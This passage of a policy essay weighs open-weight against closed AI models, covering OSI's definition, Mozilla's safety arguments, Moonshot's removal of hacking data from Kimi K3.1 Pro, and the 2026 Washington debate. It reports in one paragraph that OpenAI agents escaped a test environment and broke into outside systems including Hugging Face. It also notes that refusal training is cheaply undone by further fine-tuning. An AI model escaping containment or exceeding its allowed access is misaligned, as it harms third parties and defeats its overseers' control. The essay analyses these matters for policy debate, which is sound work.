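A government that wants to favour open source when it buys software needs a pass-or-fail test, and without one, developers can more easily claim the label without meeting its obligations. But such a test treats very different failures alike, where a scale would distinguish them. R1 and Llama 3 both fail, even though anyone may build a business on R1, while Meta's licence for Llama 3 shuts out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes replacing the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI". Mozilla could solve most of the problem more simply by writing "open-weight" when that is what it means.

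OSI may still change its definition. *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), which OSI published in November, reports on the first in a series of meetings about the definition's future.

Neither approach deals much with who governs a model. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, OSI notes that about 200 of the two million models on Hugging Face account for nearly half of all downloads. The few developers behind those models decide what they learn, and everyone who builds on them inherits those decisions. Users of R1 can change their own copy, but they have no more say than ChatGPT's users, who can't, in what the next model will be like. To get better governance, the alliance has to create it separately, as the Data Collective tries to do by letting communities set terms for their data.

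### The safety case for openness

OSI's definition sets no safety rules, so a dangerous model could qualify as open. Mozilla nevertheless argues that openness makes AI safer. It signed Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which argues that open models let many more people look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The letter also warns against relying on a few closed models, which "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

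An incident that month supported them. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote*, Hugging Face couldn't establish the extent of the break-in using closed models from American labs, and turned to a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain it. One likely reason is that investigating an attack looks a lot like carrying one out, so a model trained to refuse hacking requests may also refuse to help investigate.

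This is only one incident, and the labs could loosen the restrictions for defenders they trust. Anthropic did something like this when it gave Mozilla access to Mythos. But defenders would still need the lab's approval, which they don't need to use a model they have downloaded.

The argument that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect it is weaker than it sounds. Firefox's code has been public since the beginning, yet serious flaws remained in it for decades until Anthropic's closed model found them. Openness let Anthropic look, but it hadn't guaranteed that anyone would look carefully enough before. Weights are also harder to inspect than code. Researchers who have them can study a model's internal workings, which they can't do through an API. But finding a flaw doesn't fix the copies already in use, because a downloaded model doesn't update itself as Firefox does and stays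 the same until its owner replaces it.

The danger of a single point of control became concrete in 2026. Mythos was suspended in June, and in July *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) found that the restrictions made businesses more interested in open models. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) advises developers to keep an open model ready even if they mainly rely on a closed one. That is good advice for any business that an interruption would seriously harm. It doesn't settle whether open models make the public safer, because whoever can cut off a hospital's access to a closed model can also cut off an attacker's.

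### Safety as a property of the whole system

According to the framework, no one can judge safety by looking at a model alone. A model can't distinguish a dentist's request for a polite payment reminder from a fraudster's. Krikorian gives the example of an open model that one developer uses for a nurse-advice line and another uses for a scam-call operation. Safety depends on the surrounding system, including its filters, its monitoring and the tools the model can use.

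This is a sensible way to think about ordinary products, and Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail follows from it. It is weaker as a defence of open weights, because safety then depends on whoever runs the surrounding system, and a fraudster running an open model will leave out the filters. A fraudster who uses Claude controls only part of the system, and Anthropic can still watch for abuse and close the account.

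Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection once its weights are public. Basdevant and colleagues accept that an attacker can undo this training very cheaply by training the model further. The signatories of the July letter also concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. No one seriously disputes these facts, but people disagree about how much harm follows from them.

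One way to estimate the harm is to assess marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that from technology people already have. Basdevant and colleagues describe a six-step method for this by Kapoor, Bommasani and others. It starts by identifying a specific threat and the existing defences against it, then assesses how much worse the new model makes things. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to earlier claims about open models, they often found too little evidence to assess the marginal risk.

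### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce the marginal risk of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it by removing cyberattack material from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, still above its predecessor's 33 percent.

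The removal therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) = 9.5 / 57.5 ≈ 17 percent

Put another way, the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. That could matter to an attacker with only one chance, but most can try again. The jump from 33 to 81 percent may overstate how much the danger grew, because another open-weight model could already have been better at hacking than Kimi's predecessor.

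The score probably stayed high because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Defenders need the same skill, so if Moonshot had cut Kimi's score to 33 percent, the model might also have been much less useful to Hugging Face in an emergency like the one in July.

Removing knowledge from a model is harder to undo than teaching it to refuse. A model that refuses still has the ability, but restoring missing knowledge requires collecting the material and training the model on it, which takes a lot of hardware for a model of Kimi's size. The protection is still only partial, even against people who can't afford any training, because a user can put attack instructions in a prompt or let the model search the web.

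### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models closed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a post on 27 July. He argues that open weights may carry a higher risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks because developers can hardly restrict or monitor their use and can never withdraw them. He also doubts the July letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute even if all goes well.

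That asymmetry is the strongest part of the argument. Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox and send the correction to millions of computers within days, but no one can update people's immune systems that way. Openness could therefore be fairly safe for knowledge about software flaws but very unsafe for knowledge about pathogens.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing safety and competition. But it doesn't oppose all open weights, and it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, it trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that copy weaker than o3, its leading closed model at the time. This is a more convincing test than checking whether the normal version refuses bad requests, since attackers will modify a model if they can.

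Both companies also have a commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that they, like Google, still depend on selling access to closed models. This is a reason to examine their evidence more closely but not to dismiss it, since a self-serving argument can still be correct.

Krikorian answered on Mozilla's behalf that the power to revoke access comes from the API contract, so a lab can use it only against its own customers. The attackers Amodei fears "were never customers". They can use open models from companies that are mostly beyond the US government's reach, so in practice no one can cut them off.

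Krikorian is right that Anthropic can't make the world safe by keeping Claude closed. But Anthropic can still cut off access for anyone who needs the strongest model. Mozilla benefited from that control, because it could use Mythos to fix Firefox's flaws before attackers could download a comparable model.

He also finds it "worth noticing" that the loudest safety arguments came when models got cheap enough to threaten the labs' business, though he says this isn't evidence of a conspiracy. His own account doesn't fit that timing well, because he traces the dispute to July 2023, when Amodei told Congress that advanced open source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Good models were still far more expensive to use then.

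### The debate in Washington

Amodei and Krikorian wrote during a political fight over Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the fight to Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in mid-July. Officials considered measures ranging from sanctions to a ban on American companies using the models.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later raised the possibility of sanctions. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, meaning that it was trained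 on the answers of an Anthropic model.

If Kratsios was right, a competitor used the answers of Anthropic's model to copy some of its ability and then published its own weights, even though Anthropic had kept its weights secret. That slightly weakens Amodei's argument for closed models. Amodei wants to crack down on large-scale distillation and on sales of advanced chips to China. He says that Anthropic has never asked for a ban on open models, and that a ban would mainly affect law-abiding businesses and protect American labs from competition.

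The industry responded with the July letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The first version had 25 signatories, including Mozilla, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reports that the total had reached 77 three days later. Google and OpenAI also joined. Anthropic was the only leading lab that declined to sign.

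On 4 August the White House discussed new guidelines with AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that makers of the most capable closed American models should submit those that are especially good at hacking for government testing before release. Submission is voluntary, though executives thought it risky to refuse. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirmed that open models from American companies are exempt.

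No ban on Chinese models followed, but Krikorian's September statement that Washington had decided against one may be too definite. In October the government still hadn't published its guidelines, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could enforce it.

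Mozilla got the result it wanted, but it can claim little of the credit. It was one of 77 signatories, and Nvidia and Microsoft have far more influence in Washington. Both companies also have their own reasons to support open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them. OpenAI, which the rebel alliance is supposed to oppose, ended up on Mozilla's side.

The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because the government tests models that their owners can still withdraw but not open-weight models, which no one can withdraw once they are published. This probably does little harm for now, since American open-weight models are well behind the leaders. It would matter if an American lab published a leading open-weight model. The guidelines also don't cover Chinese open-weight models, which are stronger than the American ones.

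Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from safety rules that keep competitors out. This risk is serious if the tests cost millions or the leading labs design them, but smaller if a public body runs and pays for them.

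The July letter instead favours "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for closed models, but a developer can't take back an open-weight model after its harms have been demonstrated. A short delay before publishing the weights would help. Moonshot waited twelve days between introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing its weights, and outside testers could use such an interval to look for serious dangers while the company can still withhold the weights. Basdevant and colleagues list such staged releases among a developer's options, so Mozilla could support them without abandoning its framework.
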